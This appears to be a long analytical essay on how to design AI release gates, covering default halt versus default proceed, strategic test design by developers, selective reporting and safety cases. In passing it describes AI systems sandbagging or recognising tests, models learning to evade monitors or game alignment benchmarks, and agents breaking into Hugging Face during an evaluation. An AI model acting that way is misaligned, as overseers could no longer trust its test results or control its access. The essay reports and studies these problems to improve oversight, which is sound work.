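Suppose AI brings 1 unit of benefit per period, causes 4 units of damage if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If it can learn from adoption and then withdraw the technology, it should adopt fully at any chance up to about 39%. Between those figures, society expects a loss in the first period but accepts it because the information is worth more.

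Gans also works out what happens if learning takes place in a laboratory or if society cannot withdraw the technology. Compared with a world where nobody learns, early adoption changes as follows.

| How people learn | Society can withdraw AI | Society cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; mild pessimists try some |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

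"Optimists" here are those who would adopt without learning anything more. Even when learning requires use, irreversibility makes them slow down.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a possible disaster as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that some sectors of the economy won't be able to switch back to the old technology if the disaster comes. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. A sector should adopt the technology once its extra output outweighs its expected loss, which depends on the chance of disaster, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and how much it would then lose.

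In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. Adoption should begin with the least dangerous uses, and it takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

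If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, and a short delay gives up little compared with a long and very productive future. This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefit in the affected sectors. In sectors with small damages, faster improvement should speed up adoption.

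I wouldn't read either set of figures as a forecast. The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they differ mainly over where the evidence comes from, which varies by harm. Gans thinks laboratory learning works when a product behaves in the world much as it did in testing, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It works badly when the harm depends on how people respond, as with students who stop trying because a chatbot can do their homework. But OpenAI found out about Astra's cyber capabilities without releasing it to the public. The same model could therefore deserve a default halt over its ability to attack software and a default proceed over its effects on schools.

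### Precaution on both sides

Supporters of default halt often appeal to the precautionary principle, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry". He objects that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option. Releasing a model that might help criminals is risky, but so is withholding one that might help researchers find a treatment. If any serious risk rules out an action, the committee may neither release nor halt. People think the principle gives them guidance because they consider only some of the risks.

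The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* answers arguments of this kind by denying that the risks on each side are usually equal. If the alternative to offshore drilling is saving energy, drilling risks serious and irreversible harm, while saving energy risks almost none. This reply is fair for many gates, such as one that delays a slightly better chatbot, but it requires the committee to compare the risks on both sides, which is what Sunstein wanted.

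Sunstein kept a narrower principle for irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how likely or how large such a harm is, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) advises them to buy an option, giving up something now to remain able to prevent the harm later. This turns option value into a legal rule. It avoids the paralysis whenever one choice leaves more room to act on new information than the other.

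The word "irreversible" still has to be used carefully. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A patient who dies during a delay will not benefit from the eventual release. A halt can also close off choices, for instance if defenders needed a tool before attackers got an equivalent one. Usually, though, a company that waits two months can still release the model afterwards.

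### Limited access, general release and open weights

Limited access lets a developer learn from use while avoiding most of the possible loss. In the ten-month example, suppose a tenth of users get the model for two months and everyone else waits. Assuming the trial would reveal any danger and harm is proportional to the number of users, this plan is worth about 7.7, compared with 4.5 for immediate general release.

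The plan's value depends heavily on both conditions. If a trial with a tenth of the users has only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, as Gans's assumption implies, the plan is worth about 4.1 and general release is slightly better. If a single tester could cause the whole loss of 100, perhaps by stealing the weights, the plan is worth only 2.8. Fisher and Hanemann raised the same question about land when they asked how much development it takes to get the information.

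A trial must also be able to change what happens next. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which compares deploying, piloting and waiting for firms that adopt AI, cites earlier work in which a staged decision counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to proceed later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision at the end. A trial does not meet the last condition if the developer has already fixed the date of general release, whatever the testers report.

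Access can vary by use as well as by user. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" in which sectors with low potential damage adopt the technology freely, while the rest wait until it has a better record. This combines default proceed for some uses with default halt for others.

A company that makes a general release through its own servers can still switch the model off. Whether this reduces the loss from 100 to 10 depends on how quickly the company notices harm and whether it will act once customers rely on the model. Default proceed is most defensible here if the company monitors use closely and has decided beforehand which findings will trigger a recall.

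Once a model's weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw them. Users may discover the danger quickly, but by then the knowledge can only help with defences and decisions about later models. Gans calculates that a mild pessimist can try a little irreversible adoption, because a small trial commits society to only a small amount of damage. Publishing weights cannot be a small trial, because anyone with one copy can make thousands more.

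A developer can run the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later, which allows some learning before the irreversible step. The developer would learn little from this trial about what people do after removing the safeguards, so it would have to test versions without them separately. The case for waiting is weaker if equally capable weights are already public, because another release then adds little danger. The case is strongest for a model well beyond anything people can already download, provided someone uses the delay to learn.

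### Small errors over many releases

A false-release rate that looks acceptable for one decision can make a false release likely over many models. If each release decision has an independent chance e of being a false release, the chance of at least one in n decisions is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. In the previous section's 10,000-model example, e was 0.5% under default halt and 3% under default proceed. Over 50 models, the chance of at least one false release is about 22% under default halt and 78% under default proceed. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per model.

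In practice, errors are correlated because successive models share training methods and evaluators reuse their tests. This lowers the chance of at least one false release, but makes false releases more likely to come in clusters.

For harms that society can recover from, the expected losses and benefits each add up across gates, so a committee can judge each gate separately. But an unrecoverable disaster also destroys the benefits of every later model. A committee that leaves those lost benefits out of L will set its halt threshold too high every time.

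By contrast, requiring one model to pass several default-halt gates can stop more dangerous models, but also more safe ones. In the same example, a safe model has a 50% chance of a clean pass and a dangerous one has a 10% chance. If three gates each run a fresh, independent test and require a clean pass, only 0.1% of dangerous models and 12.5% of safe ones get through all three. If all three gates rely on the same test, the last two add delay without catching any more dangerous models.

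## How the default changes what evidence gets produced

The error rates in these examples were fixed, but at a real gate somebody has to choose the test, pay for it and decide when to stop testing. The party that loses if nobody produces evidence has the strongest reason to do this. At a default-halt gate that party is the developer, which usually also has the model, the training records and the money. At a default-proceed gate the release goes ahead if nobody tests anything, and a test can only put it at risk, so the developer has little reason to run one. Testing then falls to outsiders, who may have no access to the model and no budget. Thousands of industrial chemicals entered the American market with little toxicity data for much the same reason.

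Default halt should therefore produce more evidence, but the developer produces it to get a release approved. Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from someone who wants a particular answer.

### When the developer designs the test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result honestly. A perfect investigation would get him a conviction 30% of the time. He does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge knows how he designed it, but half the people it incriminates are guilty, so she has no better option than to convict them, and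 she convicts 60% of the time.

A developer can do the same at a default-halt gate. Suppose that 70% of models are safe, and that the gatekeeper (whoever makes the decision) releases a model only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe. Without a test, the gatekeeper blocks the release. The best test for the developer passes every safe model and as many dangerous ones as it can while leaving the gatekeeper 90% confident after a pass. Out of 1,000 models, it passes all 700 safe ones and about 78 of the 300 dangerous ones. The developer gets its release about 78% of the time (0.7 ÷ 0.9), and a tenth of the released models are dangerous.

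A 90% standard makes sense if a false release is nine times as bad as a false halt, so that L is 9 B. The 700 good releases then gain 700 B and the 78 bad ones lose about 700 B, so society is no better off than if the gate had halted every release.

| Standard and test | Releases per 1,000 models | Dangerous releases | Net gain if L = 9 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to be safe, no test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
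| 90%, developer's best test | 778 | 78 | 0 |
| 99%, developer's best test | 707 | 7 | 636 B |
| 90%, perfect test | 700 | 0 | 700 B |
| 50%, no test | 1,000 | 300 | −2,000 B |

In the last row, the gatekeeper releases any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. Every model already meets that standard before testing, so the developer does best by not testing, because a test result could only change the decision by blocking release. This gate is default-proceed in practice, even if it is officially default-halt.

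The 99% row shows that a gatekeeper can get a much better test by demanding more than it needs. But the gatekeeper has to keep to that demand, because a developer who expects it to accept 90% will design the test for 90%.

Default proceed has the same problem in reverse. If 30% of models are dangerous and the gate closes when danger is at least as likely as safety, an objector who wants to stop every release is in the prosecutor's position and, with full control over the test, could halt 60% of models. Few outsiders have that much access, but a gatekeeper shouldn't assume that an objector's evidence is neutral.

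No real developer can tune a test this precisely. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result is an upper limit on what a sender can gain from a rational receiver, so 78% is the most the developer could achieve. The result also depends on the gatekeeper knowing which test the developer ran. If the gatekeeper knows this and can verify whatever the developer reports, the developer gains nothing from the right to withhold results. The gatekeeper can assume the worst when the developer withholds the result of a known test, but not when it doesn't know the test exists.

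### Who decides when testing stops

In Wald's sequential test, one person pays for the research and makes the decision. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) divides these roles between two parties. A company pays for the research and gains the same amount from approval whether its product is good or bad. An evaluator pays nothing for the research and gains from approval only if the product is good. Both see each result as it arrives and update the probability that the product is good. The company can give up at any time, and approval requires the evaluator's consent.

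They compare three arrangements, which they match to successive stages of American drug law:

- **One request:** the company decides when to apply, and the evaluator must then accept or reject for good.
- **Open-ended requests:** the evaluator can keep asking for more research.
- **Fixed standard:** the evaluator commits to a standard before the research starts.

With one request, the company stops as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve. If research and delay cost nothing, the release rate is still 78%, even though the company can no longer design the test and only chooses when to stop.

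When requests for evidence are open-ended, the evaluator keeps asking for more because it only has to wait. The company foresees this and abandons doubtful products earlier, including some good ones. For example, suppose early results leave an AI model only 9% likely to be safe. Its chance of ever reaching a 90% standard is at most 10%. If release is worth $50 million to the company, it will give up once it expects the remaining tests to cost more than $5 million, even though 9 in 100 such models are safe.

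A fixed standard is better for both sides. The evaluator commits to accepting somewhat less evidence than it would later be tempted to demand, and the company keeps testing for longer. An AI committee that answers every unclear result with "test further", without saying what evidence would be enough, therefore discourages the research it asks for.

If research is free and nobody minds waiting, a fixed standard also beats one request, because it reveals the whole truth. But Henry and Ottaviani find that one request is better for society when research is expensive enough or delay matters enough. The evaluator demands too much evidence because it ignores the company's research costs and what the company gains from approval.

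This is a good argument against very demanding gates, but it doesn't support default proceed, since the evaluator can refuse approval in all three arrangements. It also counts only the gains and losses of the company and the evaluator, so at an AI gate the evaluator's losses would have to include harm to everyone else. Many AI tests are cheap compared with the value of a release, so delay probably matters more than the expense of testing.

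### Keeping weak applicants away

Henry and Ottaviani assume that both sides start with the same information. But a company may know its product is bad and apply anyway, hoping for a lucky result. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), Tetenov uses this possibility to explain why regulators set significance levels, which limit the chance that a worthless product passes.

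Suppose a trial costs c, approval is worth b to the company, and a bad product passes with probability α. A company with a bad product can expect to receive α × b from applying, so it stays away if:

α < c / b

A regulator that commits to such a test hears only from companies with good products. A later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), puts this level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large, expensive kind run shortly before approval.

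The result also means that a maximin regulator no longer has to reject products that pass their tests. If the test deters bad applicants, the worst outcome of using it is no worse than rejecting everything, and good products can still be approved.

This protection can fail as the reward for approval grows. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regulator that requires a $10 million trial and approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by applying, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. The regulator could deter these companies again by cutting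 the false-approval rate to 0.5%.

Their main theorem covers a regulator that knows nothing about the mix of good and bad applicants. Such a regulator gets the best worst-case result if and only if nobody can expect to profit from applying with a bad product. The regulator can cap the company's earnings and raise the cap as the evidence gets stronger, rather than give a simple yes or no, provided that the average cap for a bad product is no higher than the cost of the trial. For an AI model, the cap might be a limit on the number of customers.

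At an AI gate, the cost of testing is a much weaker deterrent than in Tetenov's average drug trial. If an evaluation costs $5 million and release is worth $5 billion (invented figures), a dangerous model must have less than a 0.1% chance of passing to deter its developer from applying. In the earlier worked example, that chance was 10%. Training costs don't add to the deterrent, because the developer has already paid them when it decides whether to apply. Liability would help, since it makes a dangerous release worth less to the developer.

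Both analyses assume that the applicant knows the quality of its product. But OpenAI didn't know in early August whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and a rule that deters applicants from submitting products they know are bad does little to prevent honest mistakes. Tetenov extends his result to unsure applicants, but he assumes that test results are normally distributed. Tests for rare failures usually find zero, one or two cases, so their results don't fit that assumption well.

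*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes another model in which the applicant is unsure and the regulator pays part of the cost of testing. At an AI gate, such a subsidy could keep a developer from giving up on a safe model too early. It would also make bluffing cheaper, so the gatekeeper would need a stricter test.

### Setting the default against the party that knows more

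Default rules in contract law usually supply the terms that most parties would have wanted. In 1989, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that some should instead be "penalty defaults", which supply terms the better-informed party dislikes so that it reveals what it knows in order to avoid them.

The standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken shaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because he hadn't known they were at stake. Under that rule, a miller who would lose a lot from a delay has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

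Default halt works as a penalty default at an AI gate, because the developer knows more about the model than anyone else and can escape the halt by sharing evidence. This incentive to share evidence can make default halt worthwhile even if most models are safe and releasing them untested would have a lower expected cost. If developers of safe models can easily show that they are safe, few of those models will stay halted, and the gatekeeper will learn a lot about a model when its developer provides no evidence.

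This argument depends on the quality of the available tests. If nobody can show that a safe model is safe, a penalty default halts safe and dangerous models alike and reveals nothing. Ayres later acknowledged that in his model with Gertner, the best rule can depend on subtle differences in the parties' contracting costs. The comparable cost at an AI gate is what a developer must spend to show that a safe model is safe. The case for default halt is therefore stronger where good tests exist, and research on better tests makes default halt less costly.

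### Selective reporting

A developer that must show evidence may run many tests and report only the best result. In the earlier example, a dangerous model had a 10% chance of a clean pass on one test. If the developer reports only the best result from several independent tests, that chance rises to 65% with ten tests and 88% with 20.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) points out that a well-chosen threshold discourages this practice only to the extent that data are expensive to collect. Repeating a clinical trial can cost millions of dollars, while rerunning an automated AI benchmark costs far less.

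Developers' public reports on their models have large gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found almost no reporting by developers on environmental effects, privacy or labour. Some kinds of reporting were consistent in earlier years and then fell sharply, which suggests that companies can report when they want to. But people interviewed for the research also blamed a lack of good tests and of staff to run them, so a missing result may not mean that someone has hidden a bad one. These findings concern social effects, and developers may be more or less forthcoming about dangerous capabilities.

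The usual remedy in medicine is to register a trial's plan before the trial starts. Registration is harder for AI because developers test their models throughout training and may already know the likely result when they file the plan. A gatekeeper could also require developers to disclose every run. Henry and Ottaviani note that private results lead to the same outcome as public ones if the company can prove what it reports and the evaluator knows how long the research lasted. For AI, this suggests that a reliable log of evaluation runs would be valuable even if some results stayed confidential, because a gatekeeper that saw one result and knew there had been 20 runs could ask about the other 19.

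In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, Michaillat and McCloskey accept that academic researchers will go looking for significant results, and they raise the bar until false findings occur only as often as intended. If a deployment gatekeeper expects ten attempts and wants a dangerous model to have no more than a 10% chance of passing overall, the model must have only about a 1% chance of passing each test. The drawback is that a developer who tests once and reports honestly faces the same higher bar.

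### Easy tests and paid evaluators

Registration and full disclosure don't stop a developer from choosing an easy test. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example discloses everything and still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants. Checklists of required tests can fail similarly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which a company satisfies formal measures that do little to make its model safer.

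The gatekeeper can respond by setting a minimum detection rate. In the 1,000-model example, the developer's best test catches only 74% of dangerous models. If the gatekeeper required 95%, and safe models still passed, 15 of the 715 released models would be dangerous, or about 2%. But somebody would first have to verify a test's detection rate on models known to be dangerous.

The gatekeeper can also leave the choice of test to an independent evaluator. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* recommends third-party audits, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that outside evaluations are often the most thorough on subjects such as bias, where developers may report little. An outside evaluator is less independent if the developer chooses and pays it. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention third-party studies that tobacco companies commissioned on the health effects of smoking. The companies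 may have found it difficult to suppress or distort the findings afterwards, but they could limit the studies' precision.

Paid evaluators can produce biased evidence without anyone lying. Suppose five honest firms use different methods, and their detection rates for dangerous models range from 50% to 90%. A developer that wants a release will hire the firm with the 50% rate, and the others will notice who gets the work. To prevent this, the gatekeeper could assign the evaluator and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer choose a lenient firm or drop a strict one.

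### When the system responds to the test

An independent evaluator may still get misleading results if the AI system behaves differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for game-theoretic models of AI evaluation that account for this. One example is sandbagging, where a system performs below its ability, for instance to hide a capability that would delay its release.

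*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses sandbagging in a model with two dates. The test stays the same, and only how much of the result becomes public, and so affects later deployment, varies. The system has no incentive to distort its performance if the result has no effect on deployment. Otherwise, changing the size of that effect also changes how the system behaves during the test.

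This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real systems behave this way. If they do, a gatekeeper can't assume that a test that worked well in low-stakes research will work as well at a gate. Evaluators could try to hide from the system which tests count towards release, but that would work only as long as the system couldn't tell those tests from the others.

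## What it takes to show that an AI system is safe enough

Before a developer can meet its burden of proof at a default-halt gate, someone has to decide what the evidence must show. *Affirmative safety* assigns this decision to a regulator, who lists the harms that matter and sets the highest acceptable risk for each. The developer must then show that its work keeps each risk below its limit.

The example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. A regulator couldn't apply these limits as they stand because they have no time period. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per day adds up to about 1 in 275 over a year. American nuclear rules are more exact, requiring evidence that a reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

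At present, developers can offer mostly behavioural evidence, which comes from observing what the model does. A long and varied set of tests is more convincing than a short one, especially if some testers try to make the model misbehave. One test design, called sandwiching, checks whether a model has learned to please its supervisor instead of doing the task. A novice gives the feedback that trains the model, and an expert then looks for errors that the novice would have missed.

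Behaviour alone may not distinguish a model that follows instructions from one that follows them only when it thinks someone is watching, but evidence about the model's internals might. *Affirmative safety* proposes a test in which developers would get perhaps 100 models that behave identically and would have to pick out the deceptive ones from their internals. As of 2024, however, research on model internals had not produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

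Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system. Ideally it includes mathematical proofs about the code, hardware or training process, but few such proofs exist for the most capable models. Operational evidence concerns the company itself, including its security, its safety culture and its ability to respond to an emergency. A model that passes every test could still be unsafe if thieves could easily copy it and remove its safeguards.

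### A small safety case

A safety case presents the evidence as an argument that someone else can check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A developer must explain why passing the recommended tests makes the system safe enough, not just report that it ran them.

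Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model, and the gatekeeper fears that it could break into well-defended computer networks. The company replies that the model isn't capable of this, which is known as an inability argument. Its safety case (invented here, and much shorter than a real one) might look like this:

| Part | What the company puts forward |
|---|---|
| Objective | The chance that the model breaks into a well-defended network in the next year is below 1 in 1,000 |
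| Argument | 1. A break-in requires finding a new software flaw. 2. The model can't find one. 3. Nothing in the next year will change that |
| Evidence | Security experts' account of how break-ins happen; 300 failed attempts by a skilled test team; a forecast of how much the model could improve |
| Scope | Twelve months of access through the company's own servers, with the weights kept private |

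Writing the argument out makes it easier to challenge. The first claim is wrong because intruders often get in with stolen passwords. A page of test scores would not have shown that the company was relying on that claim. The company can fix the argument by also testing for password theft.

The second claim is harder to repair. The 300 failures show that this team couldn't get the model to succeed, but another team with better tools or more time might. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes any model look safer. The company could give the model better tools and train it on the task before testing it. It could also check that its testers can find the same ability in a model known to have it.

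Even excellent testers may fail to elicit an ability that the model hides. *Affirmative safety* cites evidence from 2024 that AI systems could sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI now thinks that developers should track how often this happens and set blocking thresholds for it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under such a rule, evidence that the model recognised a test would count against the developer. But the rule works only if recognition can be detected, for instance in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI therefore wants to stop automated graders from seeing that reasoning during training, so that models don't learn to evade the people and programs that monitor it.

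The third claim can fail because people keep improving a model after it has been tested. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of better prompts and tools, and for extra training with more than a tenth of the computing power of the original run. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. After an open-weight release, the developer may not know when this happens.

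The argument as a whole is also less certain than any one of its claims. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the three claims, and the claims are independent, they can be only about 86% sure that all three are true. That isn't enough to conclude that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, unless the model would very probably be harmless even if one of the claims were false.

### How much a clean test supports

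The 300 failed break-ins also support less than they seem to. Let p be the chance that the model does the dangerous thing in any one trial, which counts as a failure of safety. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. After only 300, the rate could still be close to 1 in 100, and an attacker who let the model try 1,000 times at that rate could expect about ten break-ins.

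The 95% figure describes how reliable the method is. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would complete 3,000 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. The figure doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe, which also depends on how common dangerous models are. If the test finds one failure, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same limit. If the developer then changes the model to fix the fault, strictly speaking the count has to start again.

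To be confident that a system will fail less than once on average over N uses, a developer needs about 3N trials without a failure. A limit of 1 failure in 100,000 uses therefore requires about 300,000 such trials. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a lower limit, requiring less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Tests measure failures per use, and most failures wouldn't cause a disaster, so the developer must also estimate how often one would. But popular models get an enormous amount of use, so the number of trials required could still be very large.

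Reworded prompts weaken this result as they weaken Kaur's figures. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 requests, each reworded 30 times, and the model treats every rewording alike, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%. The right figure is probably in between, but the developer can't tell where from the results, because every prompt in a clean test has the same outcome.

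The trials also have to resemble real use. If 2% of real sessions are long unsupervised jobs that the test left out, and the model fails in a tenth of those, it fails in 1 of every 500 sessions overall. No number of clean trials on short jobs would reveal this. OpenAI has tested new safeguards on more realistic material by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence about known problems, but the replayed sessions can't include misbehaviour that nobody noticed the first time.

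Attackers make the average failure rate even less informative, because they don't choose prompts at random. A prompt that testers would find once in a million tries may work every time after someone posts it online.

### What safety engineers find missing

AI researchers borrowed safety cases from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think the AI researchers left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Tests, such as checking what a bird strike does, are one step among many. Safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly argue that a finished model is safe because its testers didn't find a problem.

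Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. A developer might then change its training methods to limit what the model can do with biological weapons, or reconsider a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. A gate that first requires evidence at launch comes too late for those decisions. By then the company has spent the money and wants the release, so it is likely to produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve the product.

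Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Some defenders of safety cases reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good answer for a safety case that starts early, but not for one that a company writes in the week before launch.

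It is also unclear how well the full method would work for AI. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in older industries, although most practitioners consider them effective. Long (2026), a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, adds in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers normally assure a system for stated conditions and for its intended use. Those conditions are hard to state for a model that anyone can use for almost anything, and deliberate misuse is one of a gatekeeper's main worries. Long argues that anyone who applies these methods to advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems.

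### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for safety evidence earlier in development. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new complexity emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

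Under the guidelines, developers should remove chances to cheat from training tasks and attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments where models train) to find gaps. They should also log their agents' actions in a form nobody can edit and have an alert system that can pause a run automatically. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express. A company that follows them still needs a separate safety argument before it gives the model to staff or customers.

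In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. He liked its requirements for dissenting views and senior approval, but doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to do something harmful as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it.

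Counting attempts would improve the statistics, because a model may try many times before it succeeds. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who made a similar point after the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen erosion that the design didn't allow for. Feynman argued that this was a warning, and that the next flight wasn't guaranteed to be safe just because the erosion hadn't yet caused a catastrophe.

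### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

These difficulties lead to the main objection to default halt, which is that it amounts to a ban if nobody can prove an AI system safe, because a gate that requires proof would never open.

But a gate doesn't have to require proof of safety. Nuclear regulators accept a small risk of core damage, and any halt threshold above zero also allows some risk. The gatekeeper can also accept weaker evidence for a small trial than for a general release.

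Suppose that each failure does limited harm and the developer can tolerate one. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can allow 1,000 monitored uses and be fairly confident of no more than one failure on average. If none of those uses fails, it has 4,000 clean trials and can allow another 1,333 uses. Sixteen such stages would bring the total to about 300,000, which is evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. This process never proves that the model is safe, and it requires monitoring that catches every failure and early users who resemble the later ones.

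OpenAI's rules from November 2026 partly follow this pattern. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Alignment matters more as the model reaches staff and then customers. The standard can also rise with capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a proposal that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

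So the objection fails for many models, but it is much stronger for the most capable ones. A small trial doesn't help if the first failure could be catastrophic. Developers also can't always keep exposure low. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before the question of a wider release came up.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Once OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, it had to rely on safeguards instead. A developer in that position can argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities, but Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good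 results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the models learned to game them during training.

Lowering the standard doesn't help a developer who has no way to measure a risk, because they can't show that it is below 10%, let alone below 1 in 100,000. For models with such risks, default halt may well act as a ban until the science of measuring them improves. That is an argument against default halt only if the delay is expected to do more harm than it prevents.

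Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the difficulty of guaranteeing safety is the laboratory's problem. He expects a company to train such models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi would accept some damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he thinks unlimited damage could be very different.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks that companies' claims about loss of control are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, in enough detail for rivals to copy a safety measure and test whether it works on their own models. Much of this research can be done while a new model is held at the gate, but some of it requires running the model inside the company, and that internal use needs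 a separate gate.

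## Why people stay with the default

The committees in the earlier calculations, like Kaplow's ideal decision-maker, weighed the evidence the same way at both kinds of gate. Real people often keep whatever option they would get by doing nothing, even when changing it is easy. Much of the evidence for this comes from small choices by people with little at stake, so applying it to an AI release takes some care.

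### Keeping the present arrangement

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students. One question was about how a highway safety agency should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When none of the four splits was described as the current one, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars. Among students who read that the agency already spent 70% on cars, 52% chose that split. Among those who read that the agency currently used a different split, only 16% chose to spend 70% on cars.

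This was one of the larger effects, the groups were small, and nobody had money at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised their main results in two equations, where N is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is labelled as the status quo:

- share who choose it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N
- share who choose it when something else is the status quo = 0.83N

If half of people would choose an option when nothing is labeled the status quo, about 59% choose it when it is the status quo and about 41% when it is the alternative. This bias toward the status quo was weaker when students had a strong preference. If the same is true at an AI gate, the default should influence reviewers most when the evidence is unclear.

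In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with Americans recruited online, in two rounds of 311 and 316 people. They found the bias in three of the four, most strongly for the highway budget, and little or none when people chose the colour of a new car. This may be because changing the colour has a certain result and almost no downside, whereas people may imagine hidden downsides to changing a budget or a job. An AI release is more like the budget, because it involves real downsides and a lot of uncertainty.

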